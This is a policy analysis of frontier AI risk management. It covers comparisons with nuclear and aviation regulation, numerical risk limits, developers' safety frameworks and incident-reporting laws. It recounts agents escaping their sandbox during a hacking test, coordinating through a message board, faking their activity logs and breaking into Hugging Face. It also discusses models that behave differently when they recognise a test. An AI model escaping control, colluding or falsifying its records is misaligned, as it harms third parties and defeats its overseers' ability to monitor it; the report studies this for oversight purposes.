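| Known ways of failing | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Partly |
| Stable designs | Yes | Yes | Partly, as every well differs | No |
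| Frequent small failures to learn from | Yes | Yes | Yes, though BP watched the wrong ones | Yes, but outsiders see few of them |
| Few operators who share a reputation | Yes | Partly | Weakly | Few operators, but a shared reputation is uncertain |
| Expert inspectorate | Yes | Yes | Weak in the US before 2010 | Small and new |
| Agreed numerical risk limits | Yes, within each country | Yes | Less central | None |

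Developers have a list of dangers, such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their models. Model designs change quickly. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September. Small failures are common, judging by the vulnerabilities METR's tester found at Anthropic and the repeated escapes by OpenAI's models, but nobody has shown that small failures predict large ones.

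Zhang and colleagues report that twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025. That is a smaller group than the American nuclear industry in 2010. Trout argues that these companies share a reputation, so a disaster at one would hurt them all, as Three Mile Island hurt every utility. This is plausible for a catastrophe, but after a lesser incident, customers who lose trust in one chatbot can switch to another. The developers may therefore have less reason than the utilities did to police one another's small failures.

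According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, Britain's nuclear regulator had about 670 staff and £90 million a year in 2022, and its aviation regulator had about 1,270 staff and £140 million. By October 2023 the British government had committed £100 million over 18 months to its new Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of AISI. That is about £67 million a year, or about three-quarters of the nuclear regulator's budget. But it was a one-off sum, and AISI still cannot compel developers to do anything.

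*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one developer at 0% for stating its risk tolerance in numbers, either fully or partly. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, such as whether a model can give a novice real help with a weapon. These thresholds describe what a model can do, but not how many people would try to misuse it or how often they would succeed.

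Regulation can help create some of these conditions as well as benefit from them. The NRC published its numerical safety goals in 1983, about 25 years after American nuclear power stations began operating, and Britain's inspectors learned much of their trade on the job. A government can hire inspectors, require reports and eventually agree on numerical safety goals, but it can do little about designs that keep changing or unknown ways of failing, so these are the more serious obstacles.

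### Which tools the differences weaken

Two of the tools depend heavily on measurement. A *numerical risk limit* sets the highest acceptable chance of an accident. Under *type approval*, a regulator examines one design and then lets the maker sell any number of copies. Reporting, audit and stop-work authority depend more on people's conduct, and AI's unusual features weaken them less.

**General purpose.** Engineers can list most of the ways an airliner could crash because it does one job, but nobody can list everything people will do with a frontier model. This weakens numerical limits, because a total leaves out any risk missing from the list. It also weakens type approval, because a regulator normally approves a product for an intended use. Drug regulation offers a partial answer. Regulators approve a drug for stated uses, and its maker must keep monitoring patients after it goes on sale.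 Behrens and Özcan note that regulators can revise their judgement of a drug as these data arrive. Reports from actual use would matter more for AI than for aviation, since they may be the only way to discover a use that nobody foresaw.

Aviation regulators also rely on engineers being able to trace conventional flight software back to written requirements. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) explains that this is hard with machine learning, which leaves a gap in certification even for a narrow task inside an aircraft.

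**Rapid change.** Type approval suits designs that stay in service for decades. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) calls audit before release a "moving target" for AI and says experts disagree more about what to measure than about airworthiness. Rapid change also weakens risk limits, because many developers ask only how much risk a new model adds compared with a rival's model or their own last one. If each model is allowed to be 20% riskier than its predecessor, the tenth successor can be about six times as risky as the original, even though every release passed. European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require the new system to be at least as safe, so risk cannot build up from one system to the next. Audits can still work when models change quickly if their findings expire, and an employee's authority to halt a launch does not depend on the design.

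Misuse differs from accidents because an attacker, such as a terrorist, may choose the moment when a failure would do most damage. Past failure rates are therefore a poor guide to attacks, and a model that was safe last year may be unsafe once someone publishes a way round its safeguards. Older industries' experience of this comes from their security rules rather than their accident rules. Nuclear regulators specify the attackers that a plant must be able to defeat and then test its guards against them. Banks must check who their customers are and report suspicious transactions, which the Ada Lovelace Institute offers as a model for handling misuse. RAND, the American think tank, has studied seven US security regimes, including those for nuclear and chemical plants, for lessons on securing frontier AI. Audit and reporting still carry over to misuse, but stop-work authority is useful only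 until the developer publishes the model's weights.

Aircraft designers assume that parts do not fail on purpose. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) explains that no single failure on a large airliner must be able to disable a critical function such as flight control, so designers add backups. An AI agent blocked by one control may try other routes until it finds a gap. Its safeguards then no longer fail independently, and a calculation that assumes they do will underestimate the risk that they all fail. A company's own staff may be a better comparison. Banks make sure that the person who places a trade cannot also approve it, and somebody checks the records. These controls work without an estimate of how likely a given trader is to be dishonest. Similar controls on agents, together with near-miss reports and the power to cut off an agent's access, need no failure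 rate.

Type approval assumes that a product behaves in use as it did in the test. A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, and any failure rate from the test will then be wrong. Volkswagen's diesel cars broke the same assumption with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution while they lasted. Researchers exposed it by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. The equivalent for AI is to compare a model's test results with records of what it does in use. An auditor would miss the problem by only repeating the developer's tests, but might find it with access to the logs of AI agents the developer uses internally.

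### Applying a numerical limit to a model

Nuclear regulators usually state their limits per year. Behrens and Özcan give the American limit for damage to a reactor's core as less than one chance in 10,000 per reactor per year, and the French limit as ten times stricter. Ziosi and colleagues report that Britain treats a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Another American goal is to keep the risk of death from reactor accidents below 0.1% of certain other risks that Americans already face. *Affirmative safety* (2024) points out that this is different from a 0.1% chance of a fatal accident.

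Aviation measures safety in flight hours, and its best-known limit comes from a three-step calculation. The training company Sassofia (2024) gives the first two steps, and Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* gives the third.

1. Historically, aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours.
2. Faults in the aircraft's own systems caused about 10% of these, so a new design should have no more than one such accident per 10 million hours.
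3. A large aircraft has roughly 100 possible system failures that could cause a fatal accident. Each one may therefore happen no more than once in a billion hours.

Copying this number to AI would be a mistake. Suppose a developer's agents together work a million hours a day, or 365 million hours a year. A limit of one catastrophe per 10 million hours would allow about 36 a year. A limit for AI has to start from the yearly total the public would accept, as the nuclear limits do.

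Suppose a government borrows the American figure for core damage and rules that a model may raise the chance of an attack that kills more than 50 people by no more than one in 10,000 a year. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose limits of this kind, which cap the increase in the likelihood of a given harm, in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They consider such limits more principled than capability thresholds because the limits directly specify how much risk is too much.

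The developer could not check this by waiting, because it would need about 30,000 years without such an attack to be 95% confident of meeting the limit. Aircraft makers have a similar problem, and they solve it by calculating the risk from the failure rates of individual parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Similarly, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), American regulators assess medical devices by combining the chance of a malfunction, the chance that it harms the patient and the number of patients exposed.

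A developer could try the same for misuse. The figures below are invented.

| Quantity | Best guess | Plausible range | Possible source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year to use the model in such an attack | 10 | 1 to 100 | Intelligence agencies, monitoring of users |
| Share that get past the safeguards | 5% | 5% | Paid teams of attackers |
| Chance that the model's help turns a failed attack into a successful one | 2% | 0.2% to 20% | Trials with volunteers, expert judgement |

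Multiplying the best guesses gives one expected extra attack every 100 years, which is 100 times the limit. Using the low end of both ranges puts the developer exactly at the limit, while using the high end gives one expected extra attack a year. The estimate therefore spans a factor of 10,000, even on the generous assumption that the developer knows how well its safeguards work.

To apply the limit properly, a regulator would need better data on attempted attacks and evidence that the paid attackers were as good as real ones. It would also need a similar calculation for every other route to catastrophe, repeated for each new model. Ziosi and colleagues note that no relevant historical data exist for loss of control. The nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States have reached a similar view of AI in nuclear plants. They wrote in a 2024 joint paper that "no method exists to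 quantify the failure probability of an AI component", according to the news site MeriTalk.

The calculation still has some use. It shows that cutting the share of attempts that get past the safeguards from 5% to 0.05% would bring the best guess within the limit, and that knowing either the number of attempts or the effect of the model's help precisely would narrow the range from a factor of 10,000 to a factor of 100. Even in aviation, the FAA's 1988 circular *AC 25.1309-1A* describes the numbers as support for engineers' judgement and a supplement to tests. But a precise figure looks more objective than it is. The 1970s government estimate for reactor accidents was about fifty times too low, and it was based on far better data than anyone has on AI. The limit is also a political choice, and no amount of data could settle whether one in 10,000 is low enough.

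### What would settle the question

Some of this disagreement could end within a few years if developers shared data that tested, for example, whether small AI failures predict large ones. Developers could record every blocked escape, misused password and disabled monitor in a common format, and researchers could then check whether the companies or models with more of these failures later had serious incidents more often. If they did, near-miss reporting would probably be as valuable in AI as in aviation. If serious incidents kept happening in ways the small failures had not suggested, reporting would still help people respond but would do much less to prevent the next accident.

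Researchers could also compare how often a model misbehaves in tests before release with how often it misbehaves in monitored use. If the relationship between the two rates were stable across several generations of models, something like type approval would be reasonable, even if models behaved somewhat better under test, because a regulator could correct for the difference. Otherwise, a regulator would have to rely on continuous monitoring.

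Comparing countries will probably be less useful for AI than it was for oil. The oil spill commission could compare the same companies' rigs under American and European rules, but a frontier developer generally offers the same model on both continents, and stricter European rules may also change what Americans use.

Before setting numerical limits on harm from AI, regulators need to know whether that harm can be forecast accurately. To test this, two teams could separately publish forecasts of how many moderately serious incidents, such as break-ins by AI agents, will happen in the coming year. These incidents are common enough to check the forecasts without waiting for a catastrophe. If the two forecasts differed by a factor of a thousand, it would be too early to put a numerical limit into law. If the forecasts repeatedly came within a factor of two or three of the actual number, regulators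 could begin to set limits for harms of that size, although a limit for catastrophes would still need an argument that the same method works for much rarer events.

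## Do developers keep safety promises that nobody enforces?

A developer may promise to hold back a model until certain safeguards work, then find that the safeguards are late and a rival is about to launch. A good internal culture and a duty to publish may be enough if developers usually wait in this situation. If they usually release the model anyway, or rewrite the promise first, somebody outside the company probably needs the power to stop them.

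Since 2023, developers have kept many promises that demanded little of them, but have tended to weaken the more demanding ones, especially promises to pause, before having to act on them. Outright breaches are harder to prove because many promises are vague and the companies hold the evidence.

Developers had a mixed record on even their easiest promise, which was to publish a safety framework. Companies made this promise by signing the 2024 Seoul commitments, at the summit or later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Lily Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI, counts twelve that kept it and names six that did not, including Mistral and Zhipu.

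### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues scored those twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the whole process, with each area weighted equally. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% for an exemplary commitment. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider".

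Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), G42 (24%), Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), xAI and Nvidia (16% each), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). G42's third place warrants some caution because SaferAI had helped it write its framework.

Anthropic was the only company to set testing intervals by both time and computing power. It also had an executive responsible for the policy and a channel for staff to report breaches anonymously. OpenAI scored well for having an internal safety advisory group, a board committee with access to its work, and a board that could reverse management's decisions. By contrast, Cohere excluded nuclear weapons and self-replicating models because it considered research on them too immature. xAI scored zero on protecting its model weights because it wrote only that its security was "appropriate".

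No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, and nine of the twelve had no commitment to look for kinds of risk not already on their lists. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI scored highest for their promises to halt development if safeguards failed, but each earned only 50%. Meta's promise applied only if its model "uniquely" made a catastrophe possible, so it might not apply if a rival's model could do the same.

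A company that adopted the best commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues infer from this that stronger commitments are feasible. That is plausible for governance, since other industries have long had risk officers and internal audits. The inference is weaker for the 16 of 65 criteria on which companies outside the leading five scored highest, because a company with a weaker model can promise more when it is less likely to have to act on the promise.

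These scores measure what companies wrote in their frameworks, so a developer could score 100% without doing any of it, and one with excellent private controls could score 10%. The criteria also mostly check whether a framework describes a process, so a company could do well even if it set its danger thresholds far too high. The scores are more useful for showing how few commitments some companies have made that they could be caught breaking.

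### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to grade companies' conduct as well as their documents. Its July edition covers nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to 3 June and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Seven experts graded each company from A to F in six areas, choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged the grades.

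The table compares the two exercises for the five companies that appear in both.

| Company | SaferAI framework score | Index grade for frameworks | Index grade overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Alibaba Cloud received D- overall, and DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above D+ on "existential safety", which covers companies' plans for keeping control of much more capable systems.

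Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C with a score of 2.28, but 2.3 would have kept it at C+. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether the experts agreed. The institute is also not neutral, since it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in early 2026. The panel includes the president of Encode, which also advocates regulation. The grades may still be right, but the factual findings behind them are better evidence.

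The most important finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Anyone can check this by comparing the companies' successive frameworks. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

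Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set required safeguards for each level of model ability. In a passage that PC Gamer quotes, the company wrote that this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fell behind.

By May 2025, when version 2.2 took effect, the commitment included an exception. If a rival reached a dangerous level of ability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act.

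That May the policy also faced its first real test, and the result was mostly good. Anthropic activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, including automatic filters for dangerous questions about weapons, and credits the policy with making it build them. But in the same month it narrowed the standard's security requirements. The earlier text did not require Anthropic to keep out highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the new text extended that exemption to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic (2026) describes this in its change log as a minor revision.

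Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other developers from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also publishes safety goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and a risk report every three to six months.

Anthropic (2026) gave unusually full reasons. It said its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could not make a strong case that they were safe, but the results did not prove they were dangerous. It also said that US federal policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that one company alone might be unable to provide some of the safeguards needed at higher levels, such as security against the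 most capable state hackers. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition".

The first reason is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic says it had handled unclear cases by applying the safeguards anyway. It could have kept doing so, at a rising cost. The other reasons amount to the claim that one company cannot afford to keep an expensive promise while its rivals make none, as supporters of binding rules have long argued.

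Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders regard Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment as a broken promise. Anthropic can reply that it had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and that it did so openly before reaching the levels at which the commitment would have applied. Both views are fair, but anyone who relied on the 2023 text to predict what Anthropic would do in 2026 would have been wrong.

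Anthropic has also strengthened parts of the policy since then. In March 2026 it announced broader channels for staff to report violations, including a way to ask informally whether something counts as a violation. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board, the power to request outside review of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic also reported meeting two of its published safety goals, though one was only to launch some research projects and the other was to finish an internal report.

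### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind revised theirs

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a beta version from December 2023, set up a team to look for new categories of risk and said the company would release only models with "medium" risk or lower. OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing a "high risk" model with appropriate safeguards, and even a "critical" one if a rival had already released something similar. Allowing "high risk" models with safeguards was a smaller change than it appears, because the old limit already applied to the risk left after safeguards, but the exception for rivals did loosen the policy.

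The same revision added categories for models that might copy themselves or hide their abilities, but ended specific tests of how persuasive a model is, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the changes as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for reducing them. An outside commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the new attention to misaligned models used inside the company, but complained that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI rarely specified how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked.

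In May 2026 OpenAI brought back something close to the persuasion tests. Its Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), written with Californian and European rules in mind, covers "harmful manipulation", one of the four risks in the EU's Code of Practice. The most likely explanation is that legal pressure led the company to restore a promise it had dropped when it was free to.

Stelling and colleagues conclude that Google DeepMind's third framework reads less like a commitment than its second, and they found no clear justification for the changes.

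| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| When AI research by AI becomes dangerous | A substantial speed-up, such as twice the 2020–2024 rate | A substantial speed-up from "historical rates" |
| What the company monitors after release | Misuse incidents, further tests and other named evidence | "Post-market monitoring" |
| Who reviews decisions | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
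| Comparison with rivals | No provision | A small increase over rivals' risk can help justify a release |

DeepMind has also widened its framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and internal deployment, which the Future of Life Institute counts as progress. However, the company's promises are now less precise.

All three companies' frameworks include clauses about rivals in some form. Each clause is understandable by itself, because holding back a model does little for the world's safety if a competitor sells an equivalent. But together they let the least careful company set the standard. Once that company releases a dangerous model, the others can relax too without breaking a promise.

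### Admitted and alleged breaches

The clearest admissions of missed commitments come from Anthropic. In October 2024, it reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and not designed one set of tests to provide the safety margin it had promised. It judged the risk minimal. It also extended the testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushed work. A just culture should treat small errors this way, but Anthropic was able to relax a deadline that it had itself missed.

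xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although its draft framework had promised to share test results, and published one the following month. The draft had also contained specific danger thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded those for hacking, and the final framework, issued in August, no longer included them.

The September 2026 dispute over OpenAI's missing risk tiers followed an earlier one under SB 53. In February the same watchdog, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI over a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cyber risk. Midas read the Preparedness Framework as requiring special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages safety research. OpenAI answered that Midas had misread the text. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" but said the extra safeguards applied only to models that could also work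 autonomously over long periods (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI may well have meant this from the start, but it published the clarification in the safety report for the model in question. A company that writes a promise, interprets it and decides whether it has complied is very unlikely to be found in breach unless a court or regulator takes up the case.

Nolan and Forlini report that OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra, released in September, "critical" for cyber risk, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. In the 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. The release may be consistent with this promise if the safeguards were ready, or if OpenAI has since changed the wording. An outsider would need to see the evidence for the safeguards to know whether OpenAI kept the promise.

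California made a broader accusation in November 2026, when it sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed by the California Attorney General's Office, alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The company had assured the public that it ran risky experiments under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI ignored or missed signs over several weeks that its agents had escaped. The cover page cites unfair competition and nuisance law, which California could have used even if it had no frontier AI statute.

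OpenAI disputes the case. According to Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*, the company says it published technical reports, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. Those steps all came after the attack, so they don't settle whether it followed its policies beforehand. No court has yet ruled on any of these allegations.

### What staff have said

Employees can see whether a company keeps its promises, but those who speak publicly are not a random sample. The best-known statement comes from Jan Leike, who wrote in May 2024, as he resigned from leading an OpenAI safety team, that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes it in a suit over harm to a ChatGPT user. Leike was well placed to know, but he was one person, he was leaving after a disagreement,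 and the plaintiff's lawyers chose the quotation because it helps their case.

A month later, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. They argued that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns and that ordinary whistleblower law did not cover many of the dangers. Six signed anonymously. Thirteen people are too few to show how common the problem was at companies with thousands of staff. The number could also understate how many employees shared these concerns, because people who stay have salaries and shares to lose, so some who agree with the critics will keep quiet.

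OpenAI promised to devote 20% of its computing power to research on controlling superhuman AI. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a plaintiff in Hawaii asks for a pause until the company reinstates that promise. Few safety promises are as easy to quantify, but only people with access to OpenAI's records could say how much computing power the research received.

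Published reporting channels are only a partial answer, because a written channel does not show that staff know about it or trust it. In SaferAI's study, Anthropic and G42 scored 90% for their channels and Microsoft and xAI scored 75%, while OpenAI scored 25% and most of the rest scored 10% or less. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

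### What would settle the question

Somebody could keep a public register of developers' promises. Each entry would give the exact wording, the date or event that triggers the promise, and whether the company kept it, kept it late, revised it before it came due, or broke it. Revisions need their own category, because counting them as kept would make the pause commitments look like a success.

The most informative promises to track would be those that conflicted with a launch or cost a lot of money, and there may not be many. If developers kept the first ten of these, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. That rate would be tolerable for promises about paperwork, but not for a promise that protects the public from a dangerous model.

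The new state laws also make it possible to compare enforced promises with voluntary ones. OpenAI and Anthropic each now have one framework written for legal compliance and another with voluntary commitments that go further. If they keep the legal commitments much more reliably than the voluntary ones, enforcement probably matters. The comparison would be imperfect, because a careful lawyer will put the easier promises in the legal document. It would also be of little use for studying revisions, because SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework as long as it publishes its reasons.

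To find out what happens inside AI developers, researchers would need a survey like the 2010 one of American nuclear plants, with anonymous answers from a large share of staff at each developer. It should ask whether staff know how to report a broken commitment, whether they have seen a deadline override a safety test, and what happened to the last person who objected. An outside body would have to run the survey and publish the response rate. California's lawsuit may produce evidence sooner, because a court can order OpenAI to hand over internal records and make its staff testify under oath about what they knew before the July attack.

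## Would serious incidents be reported, and would anyone learn from them?

California can question OpenAI in court about the July 2026 attack because OpenAI and the victim both disclosed it. If they had kept quiet, there would probably have been no lawsuit and no calls to strengthen the law. Disclosure laws and liability both depend on serious incidents becoming known. Even then, another incident becomes less likely only if somebody works out what went wrong and fixes it.

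Developers have volunteered accounts of several serious incidents, but California's law, the only American frontier AI law in force, apparently did not require them to. Outside researchers have mostly seen what the developers agreed to show them.

### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack, using agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable research model that only its staff could use. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, looking for the answers to the test. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report.

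| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission, having already used an internal service to leave each other messages | A team at OpenAI notices at around this time |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to agents misusing the same service during the hacking test; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | OpenAI's responders |
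| 4–7 July | The service fails late on 4 July; the next day staff find that agents had taken control of it, and they rebuild it and restart the tests on 7 July | OpenAI's responders |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects an intruder |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an AI agent, without saying whose | The public |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to connect its own agents to the attack, and it tells Hugging Face | Both companies |
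| 21 July | OpenAI announces its part in the attack | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full account, and METR and Redwood Research publish a separate one | The public |

Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that the intrusion was "different from anything we had handled before" (quoted in Bailey, 2026, *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*). The agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories, but nobody was hurt.

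In August, OpenAI staff told a security conference that the agents had coordinated through message boards without human involvement (Fortune, 2026). METR and Redwood then found that about 1,200 agents had discovered the message board, that 700 had joined the attack, and that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. But Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited METR and Redwood to events between 26 June and 13 July. The two groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated. Their report could therefore explain a good deal about the models, but not why staff let the test continue after the June alert.

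The first reporting failure was inside OpenAI. A team had seen warning signs in May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not realise that agents had been communicating or why it mattered. No reporting law could have made up for this failure, because leaders cannot report what they have not been told. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI calls the breach a "warning shot" and admits that some early signs should have led to a quicker response. It now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It also calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

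OpenAI announced its role quickly, one day after making the connection, but this is weak evidence that it would disclose other incidents. Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation and would probably have identified the company anyway. An incident in which no outsider had such evidence would be a better test. Reuters later linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed May incident in which agents had hijacked a German website.

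Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Companies may find disclosure easier once a rival has gone first. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* argues that nobody in Sacramento or Washington can say how many escapes companies have kept to themselves.

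### Four triggers, and why none clearly applied

California, New York and Illinois require developers to report a "critical safety incident" and define the term identically. Shortly after OpenAI's announcement, Arnold and Llerena (2026) compared the breach with this definition in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and concluded that the laws arguably did not require a report.

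| Trigger | Did the breach meet it? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury | No; there was no injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No; the damage was far below the catastrophic threshold |
| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | No; OpenAI arguably lost control, but there was no injury |
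| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Unclear |

The fourth trigger requires an incident to meet three conditions, the first of which is deception. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The later finding that agents faked their logs makes deception much easier to establish.

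The second part excludes tests designed to elicit the deception. KQED reads this as covering OpenAI's test, but Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading fits the wording better. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking inside a sandbox, not to see whether agents would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company.

The third part is the hardest to meet, and a court could reasonably decide either way. Arnold and Llerena point out that almost any improvement in a model's abilities could increase catastrophic risk, and that this breach was far from causing mass casualties. But OpenAI now writes that its models are reaching a level that could allow "real loss of control".

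On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told lawmakers that the breach "did not meet the threshold". OpenAI and METR published their full accounts 16 days later, so he may not have known about the faked logs. Arnold and Llerena argue that the underlying problem is that a developer has to establish deception and increased risk before it must report, although reports are meant to help people find out about such things.

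The other triggers have a simpler flaw in that they apply only after harm occurs. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the first trigger would not apply until someone was hurt.

### Wider triggers and shorter deadlines

The July text of the U.S. House's FRONTIER Act removes the injury requirement from the reporting triggers for weight theft and loss of control, and leaves the other two triggers almost unchanged. A developer would therefore have to report any loss of control of a frontier model, which would very probably include the Hugging Face breach. Erin Houchin, one of the bill's sponsors, called the breach "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

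However, the bill does not define loss of control. A broad reading would require a developer to report every agent that opened a file it should not have, while a narrow one might exclude an escape if staff could still switch the agents off. Another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, responded to the breach by seeking new language on containment (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Trahan's revisions of November 2026 also deal with near misses, which the July definition does not mention.

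The deadlines vary more than the definitions. The last column shows when a report on the July breach would have been due, counting from 20 July, if each rule had been in force and had covered the breach.

| Rule | Deadline for reporting | Due date for the breach |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 4 August |
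| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours | 23 July |
| Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | 15 days | 4 August |
| FRONTIER Act (bill, July 2026) | 72 hours | 23 July |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | 25 July |

OpenAI's public announcement on 21 July came before all of these deadlines, so none of them would have made it disclose the breach sooner. Requiring reports of more kinds of incident could have mattered much more. If the FRONTIER Act had been law in May, and unauthorised internet access had counted as loss of control, OpenAI would have had to report by about 29 May, six weeks before the break-in. Even under California's 15-day limit, the report would have been due on 10 June. For the report to help, someone in government would still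 have had to understand it and ask OpenAI what it was doing about the problem.

The report might not have helped officials much. Arnold and Llerena find that existing laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. They would also need to know how secure the sandbox was, what instructions the agents had, whether anything similar had happened before and how quickly the developer warned the victims. OpenAI answered many of these questions voluntarily, five weeks after its announcement. Arnold and Llerena suggest a short notice at once and a fuller report later, so that staff can deal with the emergency first. The EU's code already works this way, with updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

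Arnold and Llerena also want regulators to be able to adjust the definitions as they learn which incidents matter. This is sensible for a technology that changes quickly, but it can be slow. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, there is still no settled definition of a reportable incident (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). Congress could avoid that delay by writing a few clear triggers into the statute, such as theft of model weights, and leaving only the harder cases to regulators.

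### Seven choices in designing a reporting system

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) studied incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found seven choices that anyone designing a reporting system has to make.

| Choice | Options | Likely effect on the reports |
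|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning or accountability | The threat of a fine discourages people from volunteering their own mistakes |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, staff, users, victims or outsiders; a regulator or another body | More sources catch more incidents and let officials cross-check accounts |
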